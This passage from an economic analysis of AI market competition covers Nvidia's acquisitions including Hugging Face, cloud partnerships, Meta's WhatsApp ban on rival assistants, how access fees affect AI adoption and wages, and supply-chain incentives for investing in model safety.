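| Run:ai, whose software gets more work out of AI chips | Bought in 2024 for a reported $700 million | Whether it strengthened Nvidia's hold on AI computing |
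| SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers | Bought in 2025, with a promise to keep access open | Whether other users will keep their access |
| Groq, a chip startup | Licensed its technology and hired its top executives in a $20 billion deal | Whether Nvidia chose this form to avoid a merger review |

None of this proves wrongdoing. Nvidia has little to gain from shutting out cloud companies, because it earns most of its money from chips and a seller with market power benefits from more competition among its customers. It has a stronger motive to stop those customers from moving to rival chips.

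### The cost of leaving CUDA

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips. AI programs depend on kernels, small pieces of code that carry out one operation, such as multiplying matrices, as fast as a particular chip allows. Most developers use a framework such as PyTorch instead of writing kernels themselves. The framework picks the kernels for them and also runs on AMD's chips and Google's TPUs. But a company that has written its own kernels for Nvidia's chips must rewrite and tune them for a new chip, check that its models still give the same results, and learn to fix new kinds of failures.

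Most of the cost of moving away from Nvidia is a one-time cost, so it matters less to large buyers. Suppose moving costs $20 million, and a rival chip does the same work as Nvidia's $30,000 chip for $20,000. A buyer would need 2,000 chips to break even. A buyer of 100,000 chips would save $1 billion, 50 times the cost of moving. A buyer of 200 chips would save only $2 million, so it would stay with Nvidia. If AI coding tools cut the cost of moving to $2 million, 200 chips would be enough to break even.

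This helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI were among the first big outside customers for Google's and Amazon's chips. A small application maker can benefit without working on chip software by buying tokens from a company that has already switched to these chips. Medium-sized firms that run their own models on a few hundred or a few thousand chips therefore find it hardest to leave CUDA.

### Buying chips from Google and Amazon

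Large buyers can better withstand any threat from Nvidia when they can also buy TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In the loyalty example, the cloud company loses 200 Nvidia chips if it buys elsewhere. A rival that can deliver only 100 chips doesn't cover that loss, but one that can deliver 300 leaves the buyer with 1,100 chips instead of 1,000. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in one quarter, which suggests that some buyers now have an alternative that large.

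New chip designs relieve the shortage less than one might expect from the number of new sellers. TSMC makes and packages the most advanced chips for both Nvidia and Google, so a new design may just take manufacturing capacity from an old one. As long as factory capacity limits output, users pay the same price however many companies design the chips.

Google and Amazon also compete with their chip customers. Google has sold TPUs to both Anthropic and OpenAI, although it could make Gemini stronger by withholding them. In a shortage, withholding them would lose Google little revenue because it could use the chips itself. Multi-year contracts, other suppliers and Google's shareholding protect Anthropic. A startup that rents TPUs by the month has none of these protections, though it can usually find Nvidia chips if it pays enough.

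### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the best-known website for sharing open AI models. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.9303 billion. According to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026), about $11.9 billion goes to shareholders and up to $1 billion to employees who stay. Nvidia said in its announcement that the site has more than 18 million users, 200,000 companies and 3 million models.

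The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, which *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA, puts at $150 million. It looks more reasonable as a way to sell chips. At Nvidia's gross margin, extra chip sales of $17.3 billion, only 15% of one quarter's revenue, would cover it. People who download an open model need hardware to run it, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, while Nvidia's largest customers are designing their own chips. Nvidia could therefore profit simply by making open models more popular, which would also benefit the people who use them.

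Nvidia could also steer Hugging Face's users toward its own hardware. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of an effort to increase Nvidia's control over AI software and development tools. Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and keep supporting other companies' clouds and chips, and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's computing to build on the site or deploy a model from it. These promises rule out crude foreclosure, but the announcement sets no rules for search rankings, default settings or how quickly engineers make a new model run well on AMD's chips. If AMD support came two weeks late for a model that users replace after three months, AMD would miss about 15% of the model's useful life. A later Fortune article (2026) describes an industry debate about these subtler kinds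 of influence.

The risk of losing Hugging Face's own revenue would do little to discourage this steering. Even if it cost the site all $150 million of its annual revenue, Nvidia could make up for the loss with about $200 million of additional chip sales, which is less than 0.05% of what it sells in a year at its current rate. Developers' ability to leave is a better protection. They can put copies of their models on other sites, and Nvidia would have wasted its money if they did. But one developer gains little from moving alone while everyone else still looks for models on Hugging Face, so moderate favoritism might not drive many away.

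Hugging Face's previous owners had less reason to favor Nvidia. Its most recent funding round included AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which all compete with Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). Salesforce, a business software company that reportedly also tried to buy the site, would have had no accelerators of its own to promote.

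In late October, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that the Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face would let it "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not those questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). As of October 29, the department had neither challenged the deal nor announced a second request, the formal demand for documents that extends a US merger review. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

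Bologa reports that European regulators are also examining the neutrality pledge, and that ten civil society organizations have asked them to open an investigation. The organizations fear that Europe could replace its dependence on a few closed models with dependence on one company's chips. Hugging Face is too small for an automatic EU merger review, but a court ruling due in December on the Run:ai purchase may affect whether the European Commission can examine the deal anyway. Bologa also writes that Nvidia is seeking exclusive arrangements that would lock Hugging Face into its products. She cites no evidence for this claim, which contradicts the company's public promise.

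### The inquiry into Arm

Servers with accelerators also need ordinary processors, and many of these use designs from Arm, a British company that licenses them to chip makers. Arm now competes with some of its licensees in data-center chips. Bloomberg reported in May 2026, in an article Bologa cites, that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating whether Arm is using its control of the designs to gain an advantage in chips. The FTC has not publicly accused Arm of anything.

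At a trial in October 2026, Qualcomm, one of Arm's largest licensees, accused Arm of withholding chip-testing tools that their contract required it to supply. It also accused Arm of leaking a threat to cancel its license, which Qualcomm said had cut the value of a deal with Meta by $170 million. Arm replied that Meta had simply moved its spending from virtual-reality headsets to AI glasses, according to IT之家's *高通把Arm告上法庭，要求免5年数十亿美元授权费* (2026). Law360's *Qualcomm Secures $2 In License Breach, Interference Trial* reports that the jury found Arm had breached the license and interfered with the Meta deal, but awarded Qualcomm only $2. The award gives no sign of serious commercial harm.

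The trial also showed how a low license fee can give a supplier a reason to exclude its customers. A 2013 agreement capped the royalty Qualcomm pays Arm at $1.88 for a chip with five or more processor cores, and some data-center chips now have 288 cores. If Arm earned $500 on each data-center chip of its own, it would gain by refusing a license as long as it captured more than about 0.4% of the sales the licensee lost (1.88/500). If the royalty rose in proportion to the number of cores, to about $108 for a 288-core chip, Arm would need to capture more than about 22%.

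Qualcomm's lawyers showed the jury a chart in which fees for Arm's next architecture rose by 1,800%. An increase that large could be an attempt to raise a rival's costs, but it could also reflect how much more a modern chip does. Higher fees would give Arm less reason to refuse a license altogether, though Qualcomm would still have higher costs than Arm's own chip business.

### What the cloud partnerships contain

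The best evidence on the contracts between cloud companies and model developers is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 study by FTC staff of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC had ordered the companies to hand over documents, so its staff could read terms that outsiders could not.

The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained consultation rights, some control and some exclusivity, to varying degrees across the partnerships. The developers had to spend much of their investor's money on that investor's cloud. The partners also shared sensitive technical and business information. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, raise the cost of changing clouds, and give the cloud companies knowledge that their competitors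 lack. The staff presented these as possible effects to watch and did not conclude that any company had broken the law.

A cloud company has slightly less incentive to exclude a developer it partly owns. In the earlier example, the cloud company earns a margin of 8 dollars on each user of an outside model and 20 dollars on each user of its own. Giving an outside developer worse service is then profitable if more than 40% of the users that developer loses switch to the cloud company's model. If the cloud company owns 14% of the developer, and the developer earns 10 dollars per user, the cloud company loses a further 1.40 dollars for each user the developer loses, and the threshold rises to 47%.

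A cloud company's stake in one AI developer can give it a reason to degrade the service it provides to others. Suppose it loses 8 dollars for each user it drives away from an unconnected developer. If 30% of those users switch to the cloud company's own model, it gains an average of 6 dollars per user driven away, so degrading the service is unprofitable. If another 30% switch to its partner's model, which also runs on its cloud, it earns 9.40 dollars on each of them from computing and its stake. This raises the average gain to 8.82 dollars, which makes degrading the service profitable.

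Bologa notes that Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, has warned that a dominant cloud company could favor its own AI products through price, computing capacity or technical links. An OECD roundtable in December 2025 discussed similar concerns about firms that control AI infrastructure. The OECD's 2026 report on AI markets is somewhat reassuring. It found that more developers offered the best available quality than three years earlier, so exclusion had not stopped entry at the top of the market. However, that count leaves out any developers that failed for lack of computing power.

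The legal scholar Jonathan Barnett defended the partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies in 2026. He argued that most are non-exclusive and that they divide labor efficiently, since the developer can concentrate on models while the cloud company finances and runs the data centers. A developer that had to build its own data centers before training its first model might never start.

Events since the FTC study support him on exclusivity. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing in January 2025 and its right of first refusal that October, and OpenAI has since made large deals with other suppliers. Of Anthropic's minimum spending with the three big cloud companies, 44% goes to Google, 40% to Amazon and 16% to Microsoft. No single cloud company could put either developer out of business by refusing it new capacity.

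Barnett's argument is weaker on information. A developer with three cloud partners may have to tell three competitors, rather than one, how much capacity it needs and when, which could reveal the timing of its next model. Cloud companies can keep such information from their model teams, but customers cannot easily check that they do.

Non-exclusive contracts can also leave little capacity for other buyers. If large developers reserve most new capacity years ahead, a startup finds none available even though no cloud company has refused to deal with it. The shortage is enough to explain most such cases. Even Anthropic, which has three of the largest cloud companies as suppliers and investors, had to rent expensive short-term capacity. Showing foreclosure would require more specific evidence, such as a cloud company turning away a competitor and then selling the same capacity to a later customer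 at the same price.

### Phones and search engines

Software has no comparable shortage, so there are fewer innocent explanations when a company blocks a rival's assistant. Anyone can install ChatGPT on a phone, but the owner of the operating system decides whether an outside assistant can respond to a button or voice command, read what is on the screen and act inside other apps. Without this access, an assistant is less useful for booking a trip or answering a message, however good its model is.

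The operating system's owner may earn a commission when users subscribe to an outside assistant. At the traditional app-store rate of up to 30%, a $20 monthly subscription brings in as much as $6 a month. If the owner would make $12 a month from a subscriber to its own assistant, holding back the rival is profitable only if more than half of the rival's lost subscribers switch to the owner's assistant. Free users bring no commission, so holding back the rival is profitable if any of them switch, unless a worse choice of assistants reduces the owner's phone sales. Apple had a weak assistant in 2024 and built ChatGPT into Siri. Google has more to gain from favoring Gemini on Android.

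In 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully protected its search monopoly, partly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. In September 2025, he barred Google from exclusive distribution contracts, including those for its Gemini app. The ban was meant to stop Google from using the same method again with AI assistants, though he did not find that it had already monopolized them.

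Search results are also an input, because assistants use them to answer questions about recent events. Microsoft closed its Bing search APIs to developers in August 2025 and directed them to a service tied to its own AI tools. The closure took an input away from firms that compete with Microsoft's Copilot, but it applied to all customers of the old service, and Microsoft may have dropped the service simply because it earned too little.

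### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

Meta is the clearest case of a company withholding distribution. In 2025 it changed WhatsApp's business terms so that other AI companies could no longer offer their assistants there, which left users with Meta AI. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation that December, according to B.T.'s *EU-Kommissionen pålægger Meta at åbne for konkurrerende AI-assistenter* (2026).

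Meta then offered to let rivals back in for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). She gave no figures, but even a small fee could have this effect. If an assistant earned 50 cents a month from a typical user and sent them 100 replies in that time, a fee of one cent per reply would cost it twice what it earned.

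On June 9, 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp within five working days, its first use of such emergency powers since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. It said it would appeal, and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a product that many European businesses pay for.

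The Commission has since published its full decision, which MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarizes. Meta had argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out, and that its fees had restored real access. The Commission rejected all three arguments and ordered Meta to bring back the earlier terms, including free service messages.

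Meta had a strong incentive to exclude rival assistants from WhatsApp. Where it carried their messages for free, it lost no fees by blocking them, and it gained from every user who switched to Meta AI. Its ability to harm them is more doubtful. ChatGPT has its own app and a huge user base, so losing WhatsApp would hurt it less than it would hurt a new, unknown assistant. The argument about technical pressures resembles the claims of scarcity in chips and cloud computing, but a company short of capacity could limit heavy use by all business customers instead of banning one kind of product.

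Meta's ban and its later fee are documented, but their effect on competition is still disputed. The Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law. The order is a temporary measure to prevent harm and lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first.

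## Effects on adoption, entry and wages

Many businesses use AI as an input to their own products and services. When a bank or a translation agency pays a markup on tokens, it passes some of that markup on through the prices it charges and the wages it pays. A fixed access fee can also stop a new firm from opening. This harm didn't arise in the running example, where both firms were already in business and the fee only divided profit between them.

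### AI as an imported input

In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model a country that buys its AI from one foreign seller. They wrote the paper for a conference whose organizers asked authors to assume that AI already matched or exceeded the best human minds, according to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*.

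The country has two sectors. In sector B, many firms each sell their own version of a product and can use AI. Sector A can't use AI and employs the workers B doesn't need. A firm in B that adopts AI no longer needs unskilled workers, so its cost per unit is the wages of its skilled workers plus the AI seller's usage fee. It also pays the seller a fixed access fee, φ, and pays a domestic license fee, F, which goes back to households. New firms enter B until the last one just breaks even.

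### How an access fee reduces entry

Households spend a share α of their income Y on sector B. Every firm there charges μ times its unit cost, which leaves a fraction (μ − 1)/μ of sales to pay fixed costs. Dividing that money by one firm's fixed costs gives the number of firms:

N = [(μ − 1)/μ] × αY/(F + φ).

Suppose households have $1 billion, spend 40% of it on B, and μ is 1.25. The firms then have a fifth of $400 million, or $80 million, to cover fixed costs. If each firm pays a $1 million license fee and no access fee, 80 firms survive. Adding a $1 million access fee cuts the number to 40. Households also receive less license revenue and so spend less, which lowers the number to 38 if wages stay the same.

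Even if the surviving firms don't change their prices, users are worse off because they have fewer products to choose from. In this model, halving the number of products harms users as much as raising all of B's prices by 19%. A higher usage fee raises each firm's price, but it affects the number of firms only by lowering household income.

### The highest fees firms will accept

A firm can always go back to its old methods. It would then pay no access fee, and it could hire unskilled workers cheaply if their wages fell when its rivals adopted AI. Let m be the unit cost of the old method at current wages, c the cost of the skilled labor that AI users still need, and σ the price elasticity each firm faces, which is 5 when μ is 1.25. The highest usage fee at which all firms keep using AI is

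m × [F/(F + φ)]^(1/(σ − 1)) − c.

The adoption boundary is the highest usage fee that firms will accept at each access fee, and it falls as the access fee rises. Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist typically charges both fees and sets them on this boundary.

The table continues the example with m at $100 and c at $40. It assumes that displaced workers earn as much in sector A as before and that the AI seller has no running costs. In the paper, both sectors sell only at home, which leaves unexplained how the country earns the money to pay for AI. In the example, the country therefore exports some of sector A's output.

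| Rule | Usage fee | Access fee | Firms in B | Seller's revenue | Households' real income, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller chooses both fees | $47 | $0.71 million | 45 | $200 million | −3.8% |
| No access fee allowed | $60 | None | 80 | $192 million | No change |
| Usage fee capped at $30 | $30 | $3.16 million | 18 | $186 million | −6.8% |
| Usage fee capped at $30 and no access fee | $30 | None | 80 | $137 million | +15% |

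A cap on the usage fee leaves each firm with a larger profit from using AI, but the seller takes that profit by raising the access fee. In this example, so many firms close that households are worse off than with no cap. If a rule bans only the access fee, the seller raises the usage fee to $60 and takes the whole benefit of AI. Households gain only when a rule limits both fees.

In the first and third rows, firms adopt AI even though it makes the country poorer. Each firm compares its own profit with and without AI, and ignores that the fees it pays leave the country.

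### If the profits stay in the country

The losses in the table depend on that outflow. If the country's own households received the fees in the first row, their real income would be about 26% higher than without AI, rather than lower. Free AI would raise it by 44%, so market power would still waste part of the gain. The results on the adoption boundary, the shift from one fee to the other and the effect of access fees on entry do not require profits to go abroad.

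That assumption fits a country that makes no part of the AI supply chain. Athey and Scott Morton suggest it can also roughly fit a country whose AI profits don't circulate widely at home. For the United States, where Nvidia and the leading developers are based, the result therefore depends on how much of the profit reaches ordinary households.

### Double harm to displaced workers

Displaced workers may not find equally good jobs in sector A, and if they crowd into it, their wages fall. Raising the price of AI brings back no unskilled jobs in B until fees cross the adoption boundary, because each firm automates either all of that work or none of it. In standard trade models, a higher price would help these workers because firms would replace some AI with labor. Here, a price increase below the boundary mostly makes B's products more expensive. Athey and Scott Morton use the term "double harm"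 because workers lose when cheap AI arrives and again when its price goes up.

Suppose a worker's daily wage falls from $100 to $85 when AI arrives, and consumer prices fall by 5%. The wage then buys what about $89.50 bought before AI arrived. If higher AI fees later raise consumer prices by 10% from that lower level and the wage recovers only to $86, it buys what about $82 bought before AI arrived.

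A higher usage fee can hurt or help unskilled workers. It shrinks sector B and sends skilled workers into sector A, where they may make unskilled workers more productive. Unskilled workers can gain if A needs the two groups in fixed proportions, but all workers lose if either group can do A's jobs. In the latter case, a fee increase that raises B's unit cost by 10% cuts all real wages by about 4% if B receives 40% of spending.

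Lehr and Restrepo (2025) reach a seemingly conflicting conclusion. They find that an AI company concerned about labor market stability should at first charge more than the profit-maximizing price, especially if its AI may displace low-income workers. Timing may explain the difference, since a high price protects jobs while firms are still deciding whether to automate but does little for workers who have already lost their jobs.

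### Does the way AI is sold change the result?

Catherine Tucker, an MIT economist, was the paper's discussant and published *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare"* (2025). Her argument, as she explained it on the Technology Policy Institute's podcast *Monetizing AI* (2025), is that the feared outcome assumes a monopolist that can keep raising a subscription price, while new technologies often end up making money in another way. In the late 1990s, for example, people worried that Microsoft would charge companies such as Disney for a place in its browser's menu of "channels", which would have worked like an access fee and left fewer companies making content. The menu soon disappeared, and advertising paid for much of the web.

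Tucker's objection applies more to chatbots than to AI that businesses buy, the case Athey and Scott Morton study. She accepts that if firms are the main buyers, what matters is the level of competition in each layer and how much of a price change firms pass on. She also said in October 2025 that nobody had yet worked out how to support generative AI well with advertising.

The model's results on entry fit today's prices less well than its results on costs. Developers mostly charge businesses by the token, and a small firm can usually start without paying an access fee. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) argues that even if few companies make the models, AI makes it easier to start a firm because it lowers the size at which a business can survive. The formula for N can include this effect. If AI halved the license and other startup costs to $500,000,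 an access fee of $300,000 would still leave room for 100 firms instead of 80.

Firooz, Liu and Wang (2026) also expect wider AI use to reduce concentration from its current level, as smaller firms adopt AI and take customers from large ones. This forecast comes from a calibrated model and is not evidence that concentration has already fallen.

### Which firms and countries use AI

Estimates of the share of firms that use AI range from under 20% to almost 90%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17–20% of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and early May 2026. A government paper summarized by TechInformed gives a figure of just over 21% for the second quarter.

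These low figures give every firm equal weight, regardless of size. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney and colleagues report that 18% of American firms used AI around the end of 2025, but the share was 32% when they weighted firms by employment. The share reached 50–60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares two other measures. In September, 55.9% of American businesses in transaction data from Ramp, a payments company, paid for an AI product. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organizations used AI regularly, but more than a third of them worked for organizations with over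 $1 billion in revenue.

Workers also use AI that their employers have not formally adopted. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, finds that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* notes that the US is difficult to compare with Europe because the European Union's survey asks about eight specific technologies, while the American one asks a single general question.

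Imas's review of the evidence, *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, reports that use of Claude per person rises strongly with national income and is especially high in Israel, Singapore, the United States and Canada. It cites a calculation that a ChatGPT Pro subscription costs 38.6 months of income in low-income countries. That figure exaggerates the barrier, because Pro is an expensive plan and people can use ChatGPT for free. Richer countries also have more of the office jobs that suit AI, so the link between income and use does not measure the effect of price.

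### Price compared with skills and reorganization

Small firms pay roughly the same price per token as large ones, so token prices are unlikely to explain most of the gap in adoption between them. Fixed costs explain it better. If a firm must spend $100,000 on training staff and organizing its data, that comes to $10,000 per worker in a firm of ten and $100 per worker in a firm of a thousand.

A study of euro area firms summarized in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) found that a lack of skills limits AI use. It also found that firms may have to pay for AI projects from their own funds, since software and new ways of working make poor collateral. The Phoenix Center cites Humlum and Vestergaard's 2024 survey of 100,000 Danish workers, in which those who did not use ChatGPT mainly blamed their employers' restrictions and the need for training.

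Many firms that already pay for AI use it little. Bonney and colleagues find that 57% of adopters use it in three or fewer business functions, and the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey use it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. A lower price per token would benefit them little. Price probably matters more to heavy users. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) describes organizations struggling with the cost of AI as they introduce coding agents. In its survey, 40% of respondents at large organizations were expanding their use of AI agents, compared with 22% at smaller ones.

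In Athey and Scott Morton's model, the cost of reorganizing a firm would have the same effect on adoption as an access fee. The reorganization cost lowers the usage fee the firm will accept, but the AI seller doesn't receive the money. A seller that expects to keep its customers for years may therefore gain by paying for their training.

Evidence for double harm is weak so far. In Bonney and colleagues' data, only 2% of firms reported job cuts related to AI, and 66% of users used it only to help workers with tasks. Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the previous three years, though on average they expected it to cut jobs by 0.7% in the next three. Firms that use AI for only some of the work can also move tasks back to people if AI's price rises, a possibility the model rules out.

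### Low prices now, higher prices later

Investors cover much of the cost of developing AI. Anthropic's customers as a group pay more than it costs to serve them, so the subsidy goes mainly to training, and perhaps to heavy users on flat-rate plans.

Low prices can lead a firm to pay the fixed costs of adopting AI, and the firm keeps the skills it gains. But a seller may also use low prices to attract customers who will later find it expensive to leave. In the running example, suppose the developer sells directly to users and charges 10 dollars this year, although each unit costs 20 dollars to produce. It sells 90 units and loses 900 dollars. To recover the loss next year, it has to charge 33.54 dollars. Consumer surplus over the two years is 6,258 dollars, compared with 6,400 if the price had been 20 dollars throughout. Users lose even though the developer only breaks even, because at the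 discounted price they buy some units that are worth less to them than the production cost, and at the higher price they forgo some that are worth more.

The developer can charge 33.54 dollars only if switching to a rival that charges 20 dollars would cost customers at least 13.54 dollars per unit. If switching costs less than that, investors bear part of the loss, and users may be better off. That is more likely for simple requests than for products built around one model.

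Some chatbot users would probably pay much more than they do now. *What is Generative AI Worth?* reports how much money American adults said they would accept to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, and the median from $3.40 to $11.40. If people would pay about as much to keep chatbots as they would accept to give them up, a compulsory $20 monthly fee would drive away more than half of users. Keeping a free version and charging heavy users more would be more likely to raise revenue.

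Companies may also accept losses without a plan to lock customers in. Tucker thinks many fear repeating the mistake of Kodak, which held on to an old technology for too long. Search companies, for example, place AI answers above the results that earn them advertising money. Tucker also sees little evidence of strong network effects and says entry has been easier than experts predicted.

If a developer charged existing customers more at renewal than it charged similar new ones, that would be evidence that customers are locked in. A general price increase would be weaker evidence, because scarce chips or higher training costs could also cause it.

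## Investment in safety that customers pay for

A bank that buys an AI model faces costs beyond the token price if the model gives a customer wrong advice or leaks a confidential file. A safer model reduces those costs, so the bank should be willing to pay more for it. This kind of safety is part of a product's quality, and a developer has a commercial reason to invest in it. How much the developer invests depends on how much of the extra payment reaches it through the supply chain.

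### Safety in the running example

Suppose a safety level of s raises what every buyer will pay by s dollars, so demand becomes P = 100 + s − Q. The model developer pays ks²/2 dollars for safety, where k sets how fast the cost rises. With k = 2, the cost is s² dollars, and each further unit of safety costs about 2s dollars. The developer chooses its safety level before anyone sets a price.

A single owner of the whole chain would sell (80 + s)/2 units and earn (80 + s)²/4 dollars before paying for safety. One more unit of safety adds (80 + s)/2 dollars to that profit, so the owner keeps investing until

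(80 + s)/2 = 2s, which gives s = 26.7.

If the application maker is a separate monopolist, the developer earns only half as much as the single owner would at the same level of safety. An extra unit then brings it (80 + s)/4 dollars, and it stops at 11.4. With two application makers in Cournot competition, the developer gets two-thirds of the single owner's profit and chooses 16. With a competitive application layer it gets all of it and chooses 26.7 again. In general, a developer that gets a fraction f chooses

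s = 80f/(4 − f).

| Chain | Safety | Price | Units sold | Developer's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | 26.7 | 73.33 | 53.3 | 2,133 | 1,422 |
| Developer and one application maker | 11.4 | 88.57 | 22.9 | 914 | 261 |
| Developer and two application makers | 16 | 84 | 32 | 1,280 | 512 |
| Developer and many application makers | 26.7 | 73.33 | 53.3 | 2,133 | 1,422 |
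| Price at cost, best level of safety | 80 | 20 | 160 | −6,400 | 12,800 |

When a monopolist developer sells to a monopolist application maker, users pay more for a less safe product. A firm invests less in safety when another layer keeps part of the gain. The developer stops at 11.4 units of safety because the next unit would cost it about 23 dollars and earn it no more than that. That unit would also be worth 11 dollars to the application maker and 6 dollars to users, but the developer receives none of that value.

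Which firm invests also matters. If the application maker had to pay for safety itself, it would choose only 5.3, because it earns half as much as the developer from each improvement.

### Contracts that reward safety

A two-part tariff can bring safety back to 26.7 if the usage fee equals cost and the access fee takes the application maker's whole profit. The developer then receives every dollar that safety adds to the chain's profit, as a single owner would.

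This works only if the access fee rises with safety. If the two firms fix the fee before the developer trains the model, and the contract does not specify how safe the model must be, the developer gains nothing from safety and chooses zero. If they negotiate the fee after training and split the profit equally, the developer again gets half of the gain and chooses 11.4. The contract then removes the second markup from the price but leaves safety as low as before. A contract that ties payment to the model's error rate would do better, provided both firms can measure it.

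### Marginal and average buyers

Even the single owner's safety level of 26.7 is far below the best level of 80, because the owner sells to too few people. It sells 53.3 units, so one more unit of safety would be worth 53.3 dollars in total to its buyers. That unit would also cost 53.3 dollars, so the owner has chosen the right level for the customers it has. At a price of 20 dollars, three times as many buyers would benefit. A regulator that could set safety but not the price would choose 48, because a safer product also attracts more buyers.

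The single owner chooses the right level of safety for its existing customers only because every buyer in the example values safety equally. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, showed that a firm can choose the wrong level of quality when buyers value it differently. A firm with one price can charge for an improvement only what it is worth to the marginal buyer, the one who would leave if the price rose any further. The price gives no information about how much the other buyers value quality.

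Suppose a developer has 40 customers and could make its model safer for 100 dollars. The improvement is worth 5 dollars to the average customer but only 1 dollar to the marginal one. The developer can raise its price by 1 dollar without losing anyone, which brings in 40 dollars, so it rejects an improvement worth 200 dollars. The developer could also invest too much. If the improvement were worth 5 dollars to the marginal customer and 1 dollar to the average one, the developer would spend 100 dollars to create 40 dollars of value.

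Either case could fit AI. A hospital that would buy the model at almost any price probably cares more about errors than someone who uses it to draft emails and is about to cancel. If that pattern holds, developers invest too little in safety. But some marginal customers are cautious firms that haven't adopted AI because they worry about leaks, and a developer trying to win those firms has a strong reason to invest in safety.

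Selling a safety improvement separately can help fund it. If the improvement is worth 9 dollars to 20 of a developer's 40 customers and 1 dollar to the rest, the developer could offer it as an extra for 9 dollars and collect 180 dollars. The other 20 customers would go without it, although including them might cost the developer nothing more.

A regulator would need to know the average value of quality to all buyers, which Spence considers hard to find out. He suggests that rate-of-return regulation, which limits a firm's profit to a percentage of its investment, may have some advantages when quality can vary. *Environmental Quality and Monopoly Pricing* (Amir, Gama and Maret, 2019) applies Spence's approach to green products, which resemble safer AI because they also benefit people who don't buy them.

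### Quality in a chain of monopolists

In *Quality choice and vertical integration*, Economides (1999) studied a product that is only as good as its worse component. His example is a long-distance phone call, which sounds no better than the worst line it passes through. AI safety can work the same way, since a model that never leaks data is little help if the application built on it does.

Economides models two components, each made by a different monopolist. The monopolists choose quality first and then set their prices at the same time. Neither gains from making its component better than the other's, so both choose the same quality. Economides proves that this quality is lower than a single owner of both components would choose, whatever the mix of buyers.

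His numerical example shows why. Buyers' willingness to pay for a unit of quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A single owner sells to half of them and earns 0.25 per unit of quality. Two monopolists sell to a third and together earn 0.22, so they gain less from raising quality. If the cost rises with the square of quality, they choose a quality 11% lower than the single owner would, but their combined price is 18.5% higher. (Economides gives 16% because he measures how far the single owner's price is below theirs.) Consumer surplus is 60% lower than under a single owner, and combined profit is 21% lower.

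An 11% drop in quality is small compared with the fall in safety from 26.7 to 11.4 in the running example. The main difference is that each of Economides' monopolists pays for its own component, while the developer in the running example pays for all of the safety and shares the gain. If two monopolists in the running example set prices at the same time and split the cost of safety equally, they would choose a safety level of 22.9, which recovers most of the lost safety even though the price stays high.

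Economides also assumes that the two firms settle on the quality that is best for both, but they could get stuck at a lower one. If a developer expects the application maker to stop at a quality of 10, it will stop at 10 as well, because anything above that would be wasted.

### A model of safety in the AI supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a developer that supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that each put a chatbot on their website. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or the agency pays a penalty. The developer bears none of these losses directly, so it invests in safety only because a safer model lets it charge more.

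The developer first decides how much safety training to give the model. It then negotiates an access fee with each firm. Next, each firm decides how much training to add with its own data, and finally the firms compete for customers in the Cournot way. A firm's cost per unit is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of errors with only baseline training. The firm's own training is k and the developer's is n, which counts the baseline as 1. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's general data carries over to the firm's task, and β measures how quickly errors fall as training grows. If β is 1 and errors cost 8 cents per unit at the baseline, doubling the effective training cuts that to 4 cents, and doubling it again cuts it to 2. Tsoy takes this shape from scaling laws, which describe how AI models' errors shrink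 as their training data grows. He notes that Gordon and Loeb used the same formula in 2002 for the risk of security breaches.

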